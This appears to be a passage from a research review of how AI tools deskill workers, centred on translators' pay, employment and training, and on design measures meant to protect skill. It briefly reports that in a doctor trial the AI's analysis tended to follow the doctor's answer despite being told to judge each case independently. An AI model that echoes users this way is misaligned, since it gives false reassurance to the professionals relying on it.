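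Consultants used to decide on loans themselves, weighing a customer's income and debts and their own impression of the person. Early versions of the software only made recommendations, which consultants could ignore. The version introduced in 2017 decides on loans of up to $100,000 and sets the terms. The consultant enters the customer's details, receives an answer within minutes and has to pass it on, but cannot change it and does not know how the system reached it.

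The bank benefited considerably from the change. Approvals that used to take weeks could come the same day, and according to Strich and colleagues fewer borrowers defaulted and profits rose, although they give no figures. If defaults did fall because of the system, it was making better decisions on average than the consultants had, though this did not lessen their loss of standing.

The experienced consultants had built their identity around making the loan decision. One compared the old job to being a mayor or a pastor, someone people could always go to for advice. Once the software made the decision, they described themselves as data entry assistants. Consultants who had moved from the front desk or joined the bank recently had the same job description and did the same tasks, but they were delighted with the system because they could not have worked as loan consultants without it.

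Autor and Thompson would expect newcomers to enter an occupation when software takes over the hardest part of the job. Losing that part is also deskilling in Braverman's sense, and one manager said that even poorly trained employees could award loans. Strich and colleagues did not study pay, so we can't tell from this case whether the newcomers pushed wages down.

The experienced consultants defended their role in four ways. Some used the system's alerts to approach customers early, for instance when someone had applied for a loan at another bank. Some moved the conversation towards savings plans and other products, where their advice still mattered. Some stressed that they could do better than the newcomers, who would not know what to do if the system went offline. Others falsified data to get loans approved. The system turned down people who had lived in Germany only a short time, so a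 consultant might change one year to two. The supplier could detect this and tolerated isolated cases, but intervened when many came from one branch.

These consultants falsified entries to overrule a system that gave them no legitimate way to do so. The bank learned nothing from this, because the false entries concealed why the consultants disagreed. The hospital's transparency layer recorded clinicians' reasons, so colleagues could learn from them. According to *The value of Man in AI and Man*, a small-business lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang let AI alone make decisions from 2021 until mid-2023, then had loan officers make them with its help.

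The newcomers protected their new standing differently. They blamed refusals on the system, which spared them arguments with customers, and relied on its illustrated guidelines to explain what to do next. When unsure, they could ask the supplier by live chat without colleagues finding out. But some had trouble when customers asked why they had been refused. Mayer et al. (2025) describe this kind of AI as disrupting expert authority, because it changes how decisions are made and presented to clients.

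Nobody tested whether the experienced consultants could still judge a loan application well, so the study provides no evidence of skill decay. It does suggest a gap in what researchers know about translators. Machine translation may have brought people into the profession who can post-edit but could not have made a living translating from scratch, and they may be quite content. Surveys of professional associations would largely miss them because most members are long-established.

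### Who noticed the loss

| | Cancer care | Accounting | Banking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task the software took over | Drafting the plan | Calculations and reports | The decision |
| Could workers overrule it? | Yes | Yes, but they rarely checked it | No |
| Who noticed a loss first | Some clinicians, within about three months | Accountants, clients and the tax office, after the software had gone | Experienced consultants, when the decision passed to the software |
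| Performance while using it | Faster planning, slightly better plans | Fewer errors, more time for other work | Faster decisions, fewer defaults |
| Evidence of lost skill | Reports, some observation, one informal exercise | Errors after removal, recollections | None collected |

Performance figures at the hospital and the accounting firm did not reveal the loss of skill because they measured people and software together. A dosimetrist could get worse at planning while the hospital's plans improved. AccComp learned how much its accountants could do without the program only because it removed the program for other reasons. At the bank, the figures could not have shown whether consultants' judgement was fading, because that judgement no longer affected the result.

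The right to overrule a system doesn't seem to be enough to preserve skill. Clinicians and accountants had this right but used it less as their trust in the systems grew. Loan consultants didn't have it, which directly damaged their professional identity. Some clinicians also felt diminished even though they could reject any plan, so the right to overrule doesn't guarantee a secure identity either.

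How people feel about the task may also matter. The clinicians valued their intuition for a good plan and within months were worried about losing it. The accountants found fixed assets tedious, were glad to be rid of them and did not suspect any loss of skill for seven years. Similarly, in the survey of writers, those who saw AI as a rival reported more effort to maintain their skills. People may be least likely to notice losing skills in work they don't much enjoy, although two workplaces are weak evidence for this.

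### What one workplace can show

A case study can show the order in which things happen. At AccComp, people stopped paying attention long before anyone made an error, which a survey or a single test would probably have missed. One case can also refute general claims. The AccComp case disproves the claims that experienced professionals will always notice when they are losing a skill and that software does not erode skill as long as it can explain its output.

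The AccComp case cannot show how common skill loss is. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied it there because something had gone wrong. A firm whose accountants had kept their skills would not have attracted the same study, and a firm that still has its program may not know what its staff have forgotten. Several publications also appear to draw on this one case, so a count of publications could overstate the number of firms studied. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) gave an early account, and *Navigating the Challenges of Cognitive Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Ruissalo and colleagues) turned the subject into a teaching case.

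The hospital study is less vulnerable to this kind of selection because the researchers observed RadPlan's first year as it happened. But it covers only one hospital system, and the software was not the only thing that could have changed people's work. The hospital treated more patients because planning was faster, so dosimetrists may have drawn up fewer alternatives because they had less time.

A fairly simple test could have separated lost skill from lack of time. Each dosimetrist could have planned a past patient's treatment by hand before RadPlan arrived, and a comparable patient's a year later, with as much time as they needed. Physicists who did not know which plans came first could have scored them. This test would be easier to arrange than one for colonoscopy, because many dosimetrists can plan from the same scan, just as many translators can translate the same text.

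## Data on translators' earnings, employment and entry to the profession

The market value of translators' skills can fall even if no translator has lost any ability. In the economic sense, deskilling means that a job comes to require less expertise and pays less as a result. Under Autor and Thompson's theory, a fall in pay while the number of translators grows would suggest that machine translation has automated the expert part of the job, while a fall in both pay and numbers would suggest weaker demand.

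### How much work starts from a machine draft

The European Language Industry Survey (ELIS), which trade associations run every year with universities and the European Commission, gives the most regular figures for Europe. *The status of post-editing in the language industry* reports that the share of professional translation businesses using MT rose from more than 30% in the 2023 edition to 40% in 2024 and over 50% in 2025. The 2026 edition, which CIOL's *The Landscape for Linguists in 2026* (2026) quotes, describes a gradual shift from "pure production" towards other language services, at different speeds in different parts of the market.

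MT use is a looser measure than post-editing, and the reported share can depend as much on the definition as on the year. In a 2014 industry survey, 39% of respondents used MT, more than the ELIS figure for 2023, although MT systems were far worse in 2014.

*AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊, 2026) covers a talk on China's 2026 industry report by Peng Tianyang, dean of a translation school in Beijing. According to the report, companies deliver nearly 30% of translation jobs by technology alone and about 40% by machine translation with post-editing, leaving roughly 30% for everything else. It also found that 99.1% of professional translators work with machines in some way, but that category is too broad to show much about how they work.

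### How fast a post-editor has to be

A freelancer's hourly income is the rate per word multiplied by the number of words finished in an hour. If a language service company cuts the rate by a fraction *d*, the translator must work 1/(1 − *d*) times as fast to earn the same hourly income. A 20% discount requires 25% more words an hour, a 40% discount 67% more, and a 50% discount twice as many. Raising the discount from 40% to 50% requires more than twice as much extra speed as raising it from 10% to 20%.

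The most detailed recent rates come from Belgium. In the summer of 2024, Girletti and Lefer (2025) asked freelancers there what they charged for *Survey on rates, pricing methods, and income satisfaction*, and 176 gave usable answers. All the figures are self-reported. The table shows the average rates companies paid per source word and the speed needed to break even, with the number of translators for each rate in brackets.

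| Languages | Translation | Post-editing | Discount | Speed needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dutch to French | €0.10 (25) | €0.06 (10) | 40% | 1.67 times |
| English to French | €0.09 (12) | €0.05 (12) | 44% | 1.80 times |
| French to Dutch | €0.09 (12) | €0.05 (5) | 44% | 1.80 times |
| English to Dutch | €0.09 (8) | €0.05 (5) | 44% | 1.80 times |

The rates are rounded to the nearest cent, so a discount shown as 44% could be anywhere from 35% to 53%. The two columns also cover partly different groups of translators, and those who accept post-editing may charge less for translation too.

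These discounts are larger than those in a survey by GTS Translation, a translation agency. Most respondents who discounted post-editing took 10–30% off their rates, so they would need to work 11–43% faster to earn the same per hour. Some took off up to 50%.

Whether translators can work that fast depends on the language and the text. In *DivEMT*, Google's drafts multiplied the Italian translators' median speed by 2.1 and the Vietnamese translators' by 1.3. If their rate had been cut from nine cents to five, the Italians would have earned about 17% more an hour and the Vietnamese nearly 30% less. The gap between languages has probably narrowed since 2021. CIOL now thinks the old warning that AI performs poorly in non-European languages is out of date for a growing number of them. But Zouhar and colleagues found that a better draft did not reliably save more time, so better drafts would not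 necessarily have eliminated the Vietnamese translators' loss.

The formula understates the speed needed, because some of the work takes just as long with a draft. Suppose a job takes ten hours from scratch, including two for emails, invoicing and a final read-through. With a 40% discount, the translator has to finish in six hours to earn the same hourly rate. Two of those hours still go to the other tasks, so the translator must do eight hours of translating in four, working twice as fast rather than the 1.67 times the formula gives.

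In 80% of the post-editing arrangements that Belgian translators described, the company applied a second discount to segments covered by the translation memory, and some translators had to post-edit certain segments for free. A translator who reaches the break-even speed still needs 67% more words to fill the week. Without those extra orders, the translator earns as much per hour as before but less per month.

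Hourly pay would remove most of these problems, and 59 of the 81 Belgians who answered thought it the best method for post-editing. But they described only nine cases in which companies paid by the hour, compared with 63 in which companies paid by the source word.

Hourly rates are also the most direct evidence on economic deskilling, because they don't depend on how fast translators work. For work from English into French, companies paid an average of about €32 an hour for translating, €33 for revising a human translation and €25 for post-editing. Revising and post-editing call on similar skills, so the lower rate suggests that companies value post-editing less. However, these averages come from only four, six and two translators respectively, and a larger sample could easily reverse the difference.

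### What translators report earning

Girletti and Lefer found that 38% of the Belgian freelancers were satisfied with their income and 49% were dissatisfied. Satisfaction was lowest for post-editing done through companies, at 21% of 52 respondents. Even so, 64% of the freelancers were satisfied with their job overall. In *Lost in compensation*, which adds Swiss freelancers, Girletti and Lefer (2025) attribute job satisfaction to the appeal of the work and the autonomy of freelancing.

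None of this shows that rates have fallen, because the survey covered only one point in time. But a translator's average rate can fall even if no company cuts its rates, because more of the work becomes post-editing. Belgians who did post-editing reported that it made up 27% of their workload on average. If the rate for 27% of a translator's words falls from nine cents to five, the average falls to about 7.9 cents, a 12% drop.

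Translators in China report falling prices. In 虎嗅网's *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026), a profile of four of them, the founder of a translation company recalls charging 350–500 yuan per thousand characters for high-end work in 2017. The usual rate is now 150–200 yuan or less, and some jobs pay 30 or 40. This comparison exaggerates the fall because the 2017 rate is for high-end work and the current rate is for ordinary work. The article also describes companies that have lowered their rates several times since 2024, stopped paying for repeated words, and switched from translation to checking AI drafts.

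Nikolić and colleagues surveyed 1,841 subtitlers and other audiovisual translators in 23 European countries in 2022 and found only a limited correlation between experience and income. Experienced translators would normally earn a good deal more in a market that valued expertise highly. The survey took place before ChatGPT's release, so language models can't explain the finding, but platforms that split up subtitling work might.

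Book translators also report losses, mostly in surveys where they judged the cause themselves. In early 2024 the Society of Authors, a British trade union, found that 36% of the translators who answered its survey had lost work to generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced their income. In a French survey of the same year, 26% of book translators had already seen orders fall, and 79% considered tools such as DeepL a threat. Translators seldom know why an order didn't come, so the figures for lost work are partly guesses.

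### Google Translate and translators' jobs

The most careful attempt to isolate the effect of MT is a 2025 study by the Oxford economists Llanos-Paredes and Frey. It compares 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google released Google Translate as an app. If MT replaces translators, their employment should have grown more slowly where people took up the app faster. A nationwide recession or a change in federal spending couldn't easily produce this pattern, because it would affect all these places at once.

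A simple comparison could still mislead, because a city that attracts many immigrants might have both more interest in Google Translate and more work for translators, which would hide part of the harm. The economists therefore also used an instrumental variable, something that affects how much people use Google Translate but has no other connection with translators' jobs. If the assumption of no other connection holds, differences in use that come from the instrument are as good as random. With both methods, they found that translator employment fell behind where the app was used more.

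Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025) reports that a slight rise in machine translation (MT) usage reduced job growth by 0.71%. Manning's *Translation in the Age of AI* (2026) cites Frey's estimate that there would have been around 28,000 more translation jobs without MT over the period from 2010 to 2023. Most of this shortfall came from jobs that were never created rather than from dismissals, so the estimate can be consistent with Michigan Public (2024), which reported in June that the expected mass loss of translators' jobs had not happened.

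According to Convoco's account, the study measures use of MT by regional interest in Google Translate. That reflects what the public does, so a tourist who looks up a menu counts as much as a company that stops ordering translations. Translators also work remotely. If a company in Boston replaces a freelancer in Arizona with MT, the job disappears in a place where use of the app may not have changed, and the comparison does not capture the loss. Conversely, work that leaves one city may go to another, in which case adding up local losses overstates the national loss. A freelancer with half as many orders may also still count as employed, so the job figures probably understate the damage.

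The study mostly covers the years before language models became good at translation, and the later figures are worse. The Financial Times article *How AI has de-skilled translation*, on FT中文网, finds that translators' share of US employment is now almost 20% below its peak, after falling markedly over the last five years. Their typical wages have dropped below those of the economy as a whole. Translators' pay and numbers have both declined relative to other jobs, which does not fit Autor and Thompson's theory well. The US data look more like falling demand for translators than an influx of less expert ones.

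China may be different. 樊 reports that about 6.87 million people work in translation there, a number growing by 0.9% a year, while the industry's output fell in 2025. This is what one would expect if MT had made the work easier to enter. But the official output figure excludes technology companies that sell AI translation, and the count of workers must include many people who translate only occasionally.

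Freelance platforms record every job, so their data can show the effect of a new tool sooner than national statistics. In *AI and Jobs* (2023), Qiao, Rui and Xiong followed translators and web developers on one large platform through the release of ChatGPT. Translators won fewer jobs and earned less from them, while web developers won more jobs and earned more. Clients on such platforms tend to want short, cheap texts, which are the easiest to translate with a chatbot, so the result probably overstates the loss for specialists in patents or drug trials.

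### Other reasons for low pay

Translators' dissatisfaction with pay predates ChatGPT. Bowker and Rodrigues cite a 2022 survey by the French translators' society in which 38% of respondents were unhappy with their situation, mainly because of low rates and too little work. Neural machine translation had been spreading for six years by then and may have contributed, but language models are at most part of the explanation.

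Some of the pressure on translators' earnings comes from the translation companies that act as intermediaries. In Belgium, 67% of translators who worked for direct clients were satisfied with their earnings from that work, compared with 33% of those who worked for companies. Translators accused the companies of taking a large share and adding little. But many companies are also losing revenue. ELIA's *Restoring the Balance* (2025), which draws on the ELIS results, reports that average revenue fell in 2024 in every group of companies with a turnover below €10 million. Among company respondents, 77% blamed structural changes, especially language technology and changes in how clients buy translation. When a company with falling revenue lowers translators' rates, it may be passing on a client's price cut, but it may also be protecting its own margin.

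Demand has also fallen for reasons unrelated to MT. Streaming services ordered a lot of subtitling during the pandemic and then cut their budgets. The Chinese company founder's income halved in 2020, when meetings that needed interpreters stopped. By 2023, foreign firms were also reducing their business in China. *Rapport orientation 2026* (2026), from the French literary translators' association ATLF, lists a weak book trade, publishers' temptation to use generative AI and cuts to culture budgets, without ranking them.

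Public spending matters more in translation than in many other trades, because governments are large customers. Nimdzi, a consultancy, reports that budget freezes in the United States delayed public orders, and that tariffs weakened the dollar and cost foreign suppliers much of their margin. In Canada, the federal Translation Bureau, the main employer of the country's translators, plans to reduce its staff by a quarter by 2030. The effects of budget cuts and machine translation are hard to separate in such a case, because a government is more willing to cut translators if it thinks software can do the work.

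The same kind of company, in the same country and the same summer, paid nine cents a word for translating and five for post-editing. Weak demand and tight budgets don't explain this gap, because they would lower the price of all translation. The gap comes from machine translation and from how companies choose to price post-editing, and hourly pay or a smaller discount would change it without any change in the software. Better rates for the remaining work would not solve the shortage of orders, which is a separate problem.

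### Fewer beginners

The Chinese translators profiled in 虎嗅网 say that clients want people with years of project experience, which newcomers now struggle to get. Beginners used to gain it through cheap, simple jobs, but MT now does most of those, and the ones that remain pay very little and teach little that would qualify them for better work. Three of the four translators profiled no longer translate as their main job. One of the three, a gifted interpreter, now works in another field and occasionally interprets at events.

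Training is shrinking in several countries. Enrolment in Canadian translation programmes has fallen, and some of Quebec's translators no longer want to supervise students on placements. In Britain, CIOL reports that fewer students are studying languages in schools and universities, and that some university departments have closed. AI is unlikely to be the main cause in Britain, since demand for language courses remains stronger in much of the rest of the world, where people have the same tools.

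In 2025 the Middlebury Institute in Monterey, California, one of the world's best-known translation schools, announced that it would end its in-person graduate programmes in summer 2027. The closure also covers subjects such as nuclear non-proliferation, so it is poor evidence about translation in particular, although 樊 notes that many observers blamed AI.

Few respondents to surveys of working translators are young. In a profession of constant size with thirty-year careers, about a tenth of members should be in their first three years, but only four (2%) of the 186 people who reported their experience to Bowker and Rodrigues had two years or less. The true shortfall is probably smaller, because the survey went to a professional order that beginners may not have joined yet. Girletti and Lefer also recruited through social media for their survey in Belgium, and a third of their respondents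 belonged to no association. Of those surveyed, 10% were under 30 and another 20% were in their thirties. ELIS analysts have nonetheless raised the average age of the workforce as a concern. They also see hints that companies are less willing to take interns, but don't yet have enough data to call it a trend.

Lovett argues that a profession in this position can run out of experts without noticing. Fishermen see their catches shrink, but experienced translators keep correcting the machine's errors until they retire, so the profession appears stable while they are still working. Companies can't solve the shortage by hiring from competitors, because that doesn't increase the number of experts. The early sign is a fall in junior hiring relative to senior hiring. The Chinese translators describe such a fall, but nobody seems to have measured it for translation.

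The argument has a weak point when applied to translators. If experienced translators were becoming scarce, their rates should be rising, but their most common complaint at present is too little work. The fall in the number of beginners may be a sensible response to a shrinking market. Lovett also excludes professions whose whole function AI takes over, which may already describe the translation of some kinds of text, such as the hotel websites and product listings on which people once learned the trade. The danger of a shortage is greatest for contracts, drug leaflets and court documents, where mistakes have serious consequences and people will have to check machine translations for a long time. A translator needs years of practice to do that well, so if rates for such work start to rise, the people who could have met the demand will already have chosen other careers.

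## Tool designs and workplace rules intended to protect skill and satisfaction

Companies and professional bodies could act before a shortage of experts appears by changing the tool, when in a task people use it, how much work they do without it, or the terms of the job. Researchers have tested only some of these measures, mostly on doctors, students and online volunteers. The experiments on interactive post-editing and error highlighting involved translators, but none tested the translators' unaided work afterwards.

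### Choosing whether and how to use the machine

A company can send translators the source text and let each decide whether to open a machine draft. This is meant to protect translators' control over their work and, through it, their satisfaction. The video game translators gave this approach some support, since they preferred suggestions they could ignore to full post-editing. But the company loses its discount because it can't know in advance how much of the draft a translator will use.

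Many tools give professionals a narrower choice, in which the AI writes and they decide what it should work on. Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, tested this with 800 online volunteers, who had 15 minutes to prepare for a humanitarian negotiation from 15 documents. One group had only the documents, and a second also had a chatbot. A third received a finished AI analysis, arranged under headings that professional negotiators use. A fourth started with the same headings but no text, and chose which questions the AI should pursue.

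Participants who used AI covered the case more thoroughly than those who worked alone, and all groups felt about equally in control. But those who used AI felt less ownership of the result, and this sense of ownership was weakest among those who chose the questions but did not write the answers. No version of the AI made the task feel easier than working alone.

Ma and colleagues suggest that the AI could supply an outline and people could write the content. Translators who look up a term in a chatbot and then write the sentence themselves already work roughly this way. The volunteers had no identity as negotiators, so the experiment measured their attachment to one piece of work. Professionals may react differently.

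*Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) asked people to compare an AI-assisted task that felt like their own with one that did not. Respondents said the difference was who had led the process. One who had only approved the AI's output said, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." Yet only 42% were sure that, without AI, they could have done the task that felt like their own, compared with 63% for the other task. A tool that makes people feel in charge can therefore protect their identity while they come to depend on it, and they can't rely on their sense of ownership to detect that dependence.

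Choice is probably a weaker protection for beginners, who have to judge which parts of a job they can safely hand over. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, cite a study of 157 first-year medical students in which 95% to 98% overestimated their performance. They propose sorting training tasks into four groups: tasks AI does outright, tasks it does alongside an expert, tasks where it helps a learner who keeps doing the thinking, and tasks that students learn from a person without AI. Nobody has tested the scheme. It asks learners to sort tasks as they go, but given how badly the medical students judged themselves, a teacher should probably do the sorting.

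Experienced translators take a similar view of their own tools. Most of those Chechelnitsky and colleagues interviewed were open to CAT and AI tools, provided the user was a professional trained for that kind of text. They wanted people who can already tell when a draft is wrong to have a choice about using the tools.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Some designs make people record their own judgement before the software shows its suggestion. The aim is to keep them practising that judgement and to reduce automation bias, since people who already have an answer should find it easier to notice when the machine's is wrong.

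Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this on 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. They read short classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and the reason for it. A panel of seven experts had settled the right answers beforehand, and half of the AI recommendations the trainees saw were misleading. One scenario described a student who rarely spoke up in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading recommendation was to call on students at random, on the grounds that silence showed a lack of engagement.

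| Correct plan and reason | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When the AI was wrong | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| When the AI was right | 65.2% | 66.2% |

When the AI's advice was wrong, trainees who judged first did about as well as a comparison group without AI, while those who saw the advice first did worse than that group. Judging first probably has a drawback, which is that people cling to their own answer and ignore good advice. The one-point gap in the bottom row could be due to chance, although the study was too small to rule out a modest loss.

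The benefit of judging first depends on how often the machine is wrong. If *w* is the share of wrong suggestions, judging first changes the average score by 16.2 × *w* − 1.0 × (1 − *w*) percentage points. The gain is 7.6 points when half the suggestions are wrong, as in this experiment, and 0.7 points when 10% are wrong. It disappears below about 6%. These figures are rough because the one-point loss is very uncertain, but they suggest that judging first helps little with a very accurate machine unless the remaining errors are serious.

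That may be why a trial with doctors found no overall benefit from answering before seeing the AI's opinion. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss diagnoses. On its own, the AI scored 87% or 90% (the paper gives both figures). Doctors who saw its opinion first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before consulting it and 82% after. The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better on the part of the score covering the final diagnosis and next steps.

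Answering first also took longer, an average of 688 seconds per case against 631, but the difference was not significant. After Everett and colleagues excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds, or about 15%.

Another problem in the transcripts was that the software's analysis seemed to follow the doctor's answer, even though it was instructed to analyse each case independently first. A translator who asks a chatbot for its opinion of a finished translation may get the same false reassurance. Asking for a separate translation and comparing the two would be safer.

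Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that showing radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. Having people make their own judgment before they see the AI's could make this worse, so it suits tasks where people tend to accept too much of what the AI produces. Post-editing is probably one, given how many planted errors the Dutch post-editors missed.

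In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested "cognitive forcing" designs, which made people ask for the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or answer before seeing it. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when the AI's suggestions merely came with explanations, but they liked the most effective designs least. Employers who rely on satisfaction scores might therefore drop the designs that most improve accuracy.

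A 2026 experiment on workplace writing found a similar conflict. According to Penn State, professionals wrote a text by hand, collaborated with AI, or copied and pasted its output. Copying reduced their feeling of ownership by nearly 20%. HR Dive reports that it also reduced their confidence in their own ability and the meaning they found in the work by 10%, but they enjoyed the task more. Ma and colleagues, who cite the experiment, note that people who drafted the text before asking AI to refine it did better than copiers on ownership, confidence and meaning. The order in which people write and use AI therefore seems to matter for identity as well as accuracy.

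Employers may also have a legal reason to have experts judge a case before seeing the AI's output. In a study reported by AJMC (2026), mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, and the patient was harmed. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, knowing the AI's finding, 74.7% of jurors sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it.

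All of this is harder to apply to translation than to diagnosis. A doctor can write down a provisional diagnosis in a minute, but a translator who forms an answer first has already translated the text. At the Italian speeds in *DivEMT*, translating first would more than double the time, not counting the time needed to compare the versions. As a quicker compromise, the translator could read the document, settle the main terms and mark the difficult passages before opening the draft. This would restore some of the research that post-editing cuts out, but nobody seems to have tested it.

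For contracts or drug leaflets, the full cost of human translation may be justified. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a procedure where a person and an AI assess each case separately and a person approves the final choice. The paper reports that combining independent judgements makes decisions more accurate, and suggests that the usual arrangement, where AI advises and a human decides, may deskill people. In translation, a person and a machine could each translate the text, and a reviser could check every place where the two versions differ in meaning. The buyer would still pay for a translation and a revision, so machine translation would improve quality but not save money.

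### Scheduled work without the tool

Regular work without the machine is the most direct remedy for skill decay, if Bainbridge was right. A few of the cancer clinicians had already chosen to plan a case by hand each week. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* reports broad support for more formal measures. Of the 118 lung specialists surveyed, 84% supported training sessions without AI and 86% supported practice on simulators. Fewer (70%) supported a governance framework that would include a minimum number of unassisted procedures. These are opinions, so they are weak evidence of whether such measures work.

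Aviation is the usual precedent. According to the same paper, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires a minimum number of hours of manual flying, but the agency's best-known text on the subject, a 2013 safety alert, only encourages airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. The advice makes sense given the study in which recent practice predicted how well pilots flew by hand better than total experience did. That study doesn't establish how much practice is enough, or whether advice changes what airlines do. In medicine, the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy named deskilling as a risk of AI in its 2019 guidance, before most clinics had such software.

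Practice without the tool need not reduce output much. If a full-time post-editor translates from scratch on one working day in 20, they produce 47% of their usual output that day at the Italian speeds in *DivEMT*, which lowers the month's output by about 2.6%. At the Vietnamese speeds, the loss is 1.1%. It could not exceed 5%, the whole of that day's output, even if machine drafts needed almost no editing. But a freelancer whose clients send only post-editing jobs would bear the loss alone, about half a day's income each month at the Italian speeds.

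One day a month of unaided work may also be too little. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning post-editors to no unaided work, one day a month or one day a week, and testing them at the start and after a year.

Testing people without the tool can reveal a decline in skill that they and their employers often fail to notice. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* proposes checking doctors' reasoning periodically with the AI off. It also proposes that each doctor control the records of how they work with the AI, and that these records be kept separate from staff evaluation, since doctors who expect a manager to read them may hide their doubts. The cancer hospital's transparency layer had a similar separation.

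An employer that never sees the results can't tell whether its staff still have the skill. Reporting only department averages might be a reasonable compromise, but it is untested, and in a small department the averages would reveal a good deal about individuals.

### Tools that teach

Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, tested software that shows trainees how an expert would move and leaves them to do the work. Most evidence on skill concerns tools that do part of the job for people. The task was sewing up a kidney with a surgical robot after removing a tumour, which surgeons regard as one of the hardest parts of that operation.

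The software learned from videos of 50 operations by five senior surgeons. It tracks the instrument that holds the needle and predicts where an expert would move it next. The trainee sees a thin red line along the predicted path and a yellow arrow showing its direction.

Zhou and colleagues randomly divided 24 novices into two equal groups. Each novice sewed up ten identical wounds in pig kidneys over a week. One group saw the line during the seven practice attempts. Neither group saw it on the first, fifth and tenth attempts, which measured unaided performance.

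| Final unaided attempt | Practised with guidance | Practised without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to close the wound | 310 seconds | 383 seconds |
| Longest gap left in the wound | 3.5 mm | 5.3 mm |
| Technical skill, out of 30 | 20.9 | 17.7 |

Both groups started with a skill score of 11.8. At the end, the guided group did better on six of eight measures. The number of failed stitches did not differ significantly, and neither group tore the tissue in the final attempt. Even the guided trainees took 1.38 times as long as experienced surgeons.

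This is a better result than that of the less experienced Norwegian endoscopists, who improved with detection software only while it was on. This is possibly because the suturing software did none of the suturing, so every trainee had to drive the needle through the tissue and could feel and see the result. The programmers who asked an AI assistant for explanations and then fixed their own errors also did far better on the later quiz than those who delegated the work.

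Trainees took the final test at the end of the same week, so the trial can't show whether the advantage lasted a month. It also doesn't show whether the red line is better than a surgeon's advice, because the other group practised without any guidance. Trainees rated the software relatively low for helping them depend on it less, and Zhou and colleagues suggest fading the line out as a trainee improves. The trial bears on never-skilling rather than deskilling, because novices have little skill to lose, although Zhou and colleagues see it as an answer to worries about deskilling.

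A translation tool on this model would wait until a learner had translated a sentence before pointing out a missed term or showing how experienced translators had handled a similar sentence. Developers could build it from translation memories that companies already own. It would save the learner no time, and a company paying by the word has little reason to buy it, so universities are more likely customers.

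### Contracts, standards and campaigns

A well-designed tool won't help translators much if they are paid for only half the time a job takes. Sakamoto and colleagues urge language service companies to review post-editing pay urgently, supply a stable flow of work and involve freelancers in deciding how that work is arranged. They hope that better conditions would let experienced translators "learn to like" post-editing. ITI adds that companies should build lasting relationships with a pool of translators instead of treating them as interchangeable between projects. No company appears to have published a trial of any of these measures.

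Hourly pay, which most of the Belgian freelancers preferred, has the clearest rationale. It removes the post-editor's reason to skim, and no one has to predict how useful a draft will be, because the client's savings depend on how much time the draft actually saves.

Under hourly pay, the company would bear the risk that a job takes longer than expected, and would want to check the hours. The obvious way is to use the software's timing log, which could bring back the close monitoring that translators resent. A trial could give the same texts to similar translators, paying some by the hour and others a discounted rate per word, then compare the errors they catch and how they rate the work. The published post-editing experiments mostly kept pay the same for everyone, so they can't be used to compare these two kinds of pay.

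A stable volume of work would address the most common complaint in the ITI survey's open answers, which was too little work. But a company with falling revenue may be unable to promise this, and a guaranteed supply of badly paid post-editing would do little for skill or identity. Giving translators a say costs less. For example, a company could show them a sample of the draft before agreeing a rate and let them reject a bad draft.

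Crediting the translator by name is meant to protect identity. The nearest evidence is an experiment Brookings describes, in which people judged identical advertising slogans more harshly when a label said AI had made them. The label slightly lowered how meaningful people found the task and had a larger effect on how much effort they wanted to put in. The participants were not translators and had not worked with an AI. If the effect carries over, a text that a client calls "AI output to fix" would get less care than the same text described as a translation in progress. Credit also has a risk, since one client in Mao and Zheng's interviews paid less after asking a translator to disclose the use of AI.

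The international standard for post-editing, ISO 18587, covers the process of full post-editing and the competences a post-editor needs. A client who insists on it gets some assurance that the person correcting the text can translate, which is what Chechelnitsky's interviewees wanted. The standard does not cover rates, deadlines or the right to refuse a job, so a company could follow it and still offer terms under which translators cannot afford to work carefully.

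Spanish audiovisual translators want to keep post-editing from taking over their field. Their association, ATRAE, runs a campaign called *Traducción humana* ("human translation") that asks people to sign a manifesto and calls for ethical regulation of AI. The campaign's videos show errors in machine-translated games and series, discuss how post-editing affects working conditions, and advise translators on resisting it. One video, in four of Spain's official languages, argues that refusing to post-edit does not mean opposing progress.

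A lone freelancer who refuses a job usually loses it to someone else, so a joint campaign makes more sense than individual refusal. Audiovisual translators can also argue on quality, since post-edited television subtitles did worse than unaided ones in at least one experiment. But the campaign will work only if broadcasters and viewers care about the difference, and there is no published evidence yet that it has changed rates or the share of work that starts from a machine draft.

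### Whether an old skill is worth the money

Some of these measures spend money on preserving skills that machines may have made redundant. Newspapers, for example, do not keep their staff in practice at setting type by hand. In the trial with doctors, the AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors who worked with it, so a hospital manager might reasonably ask what more practice would achieve. For hotel listings that a machine already translates well, paying people to keep drafting them by hand seems wasteful.

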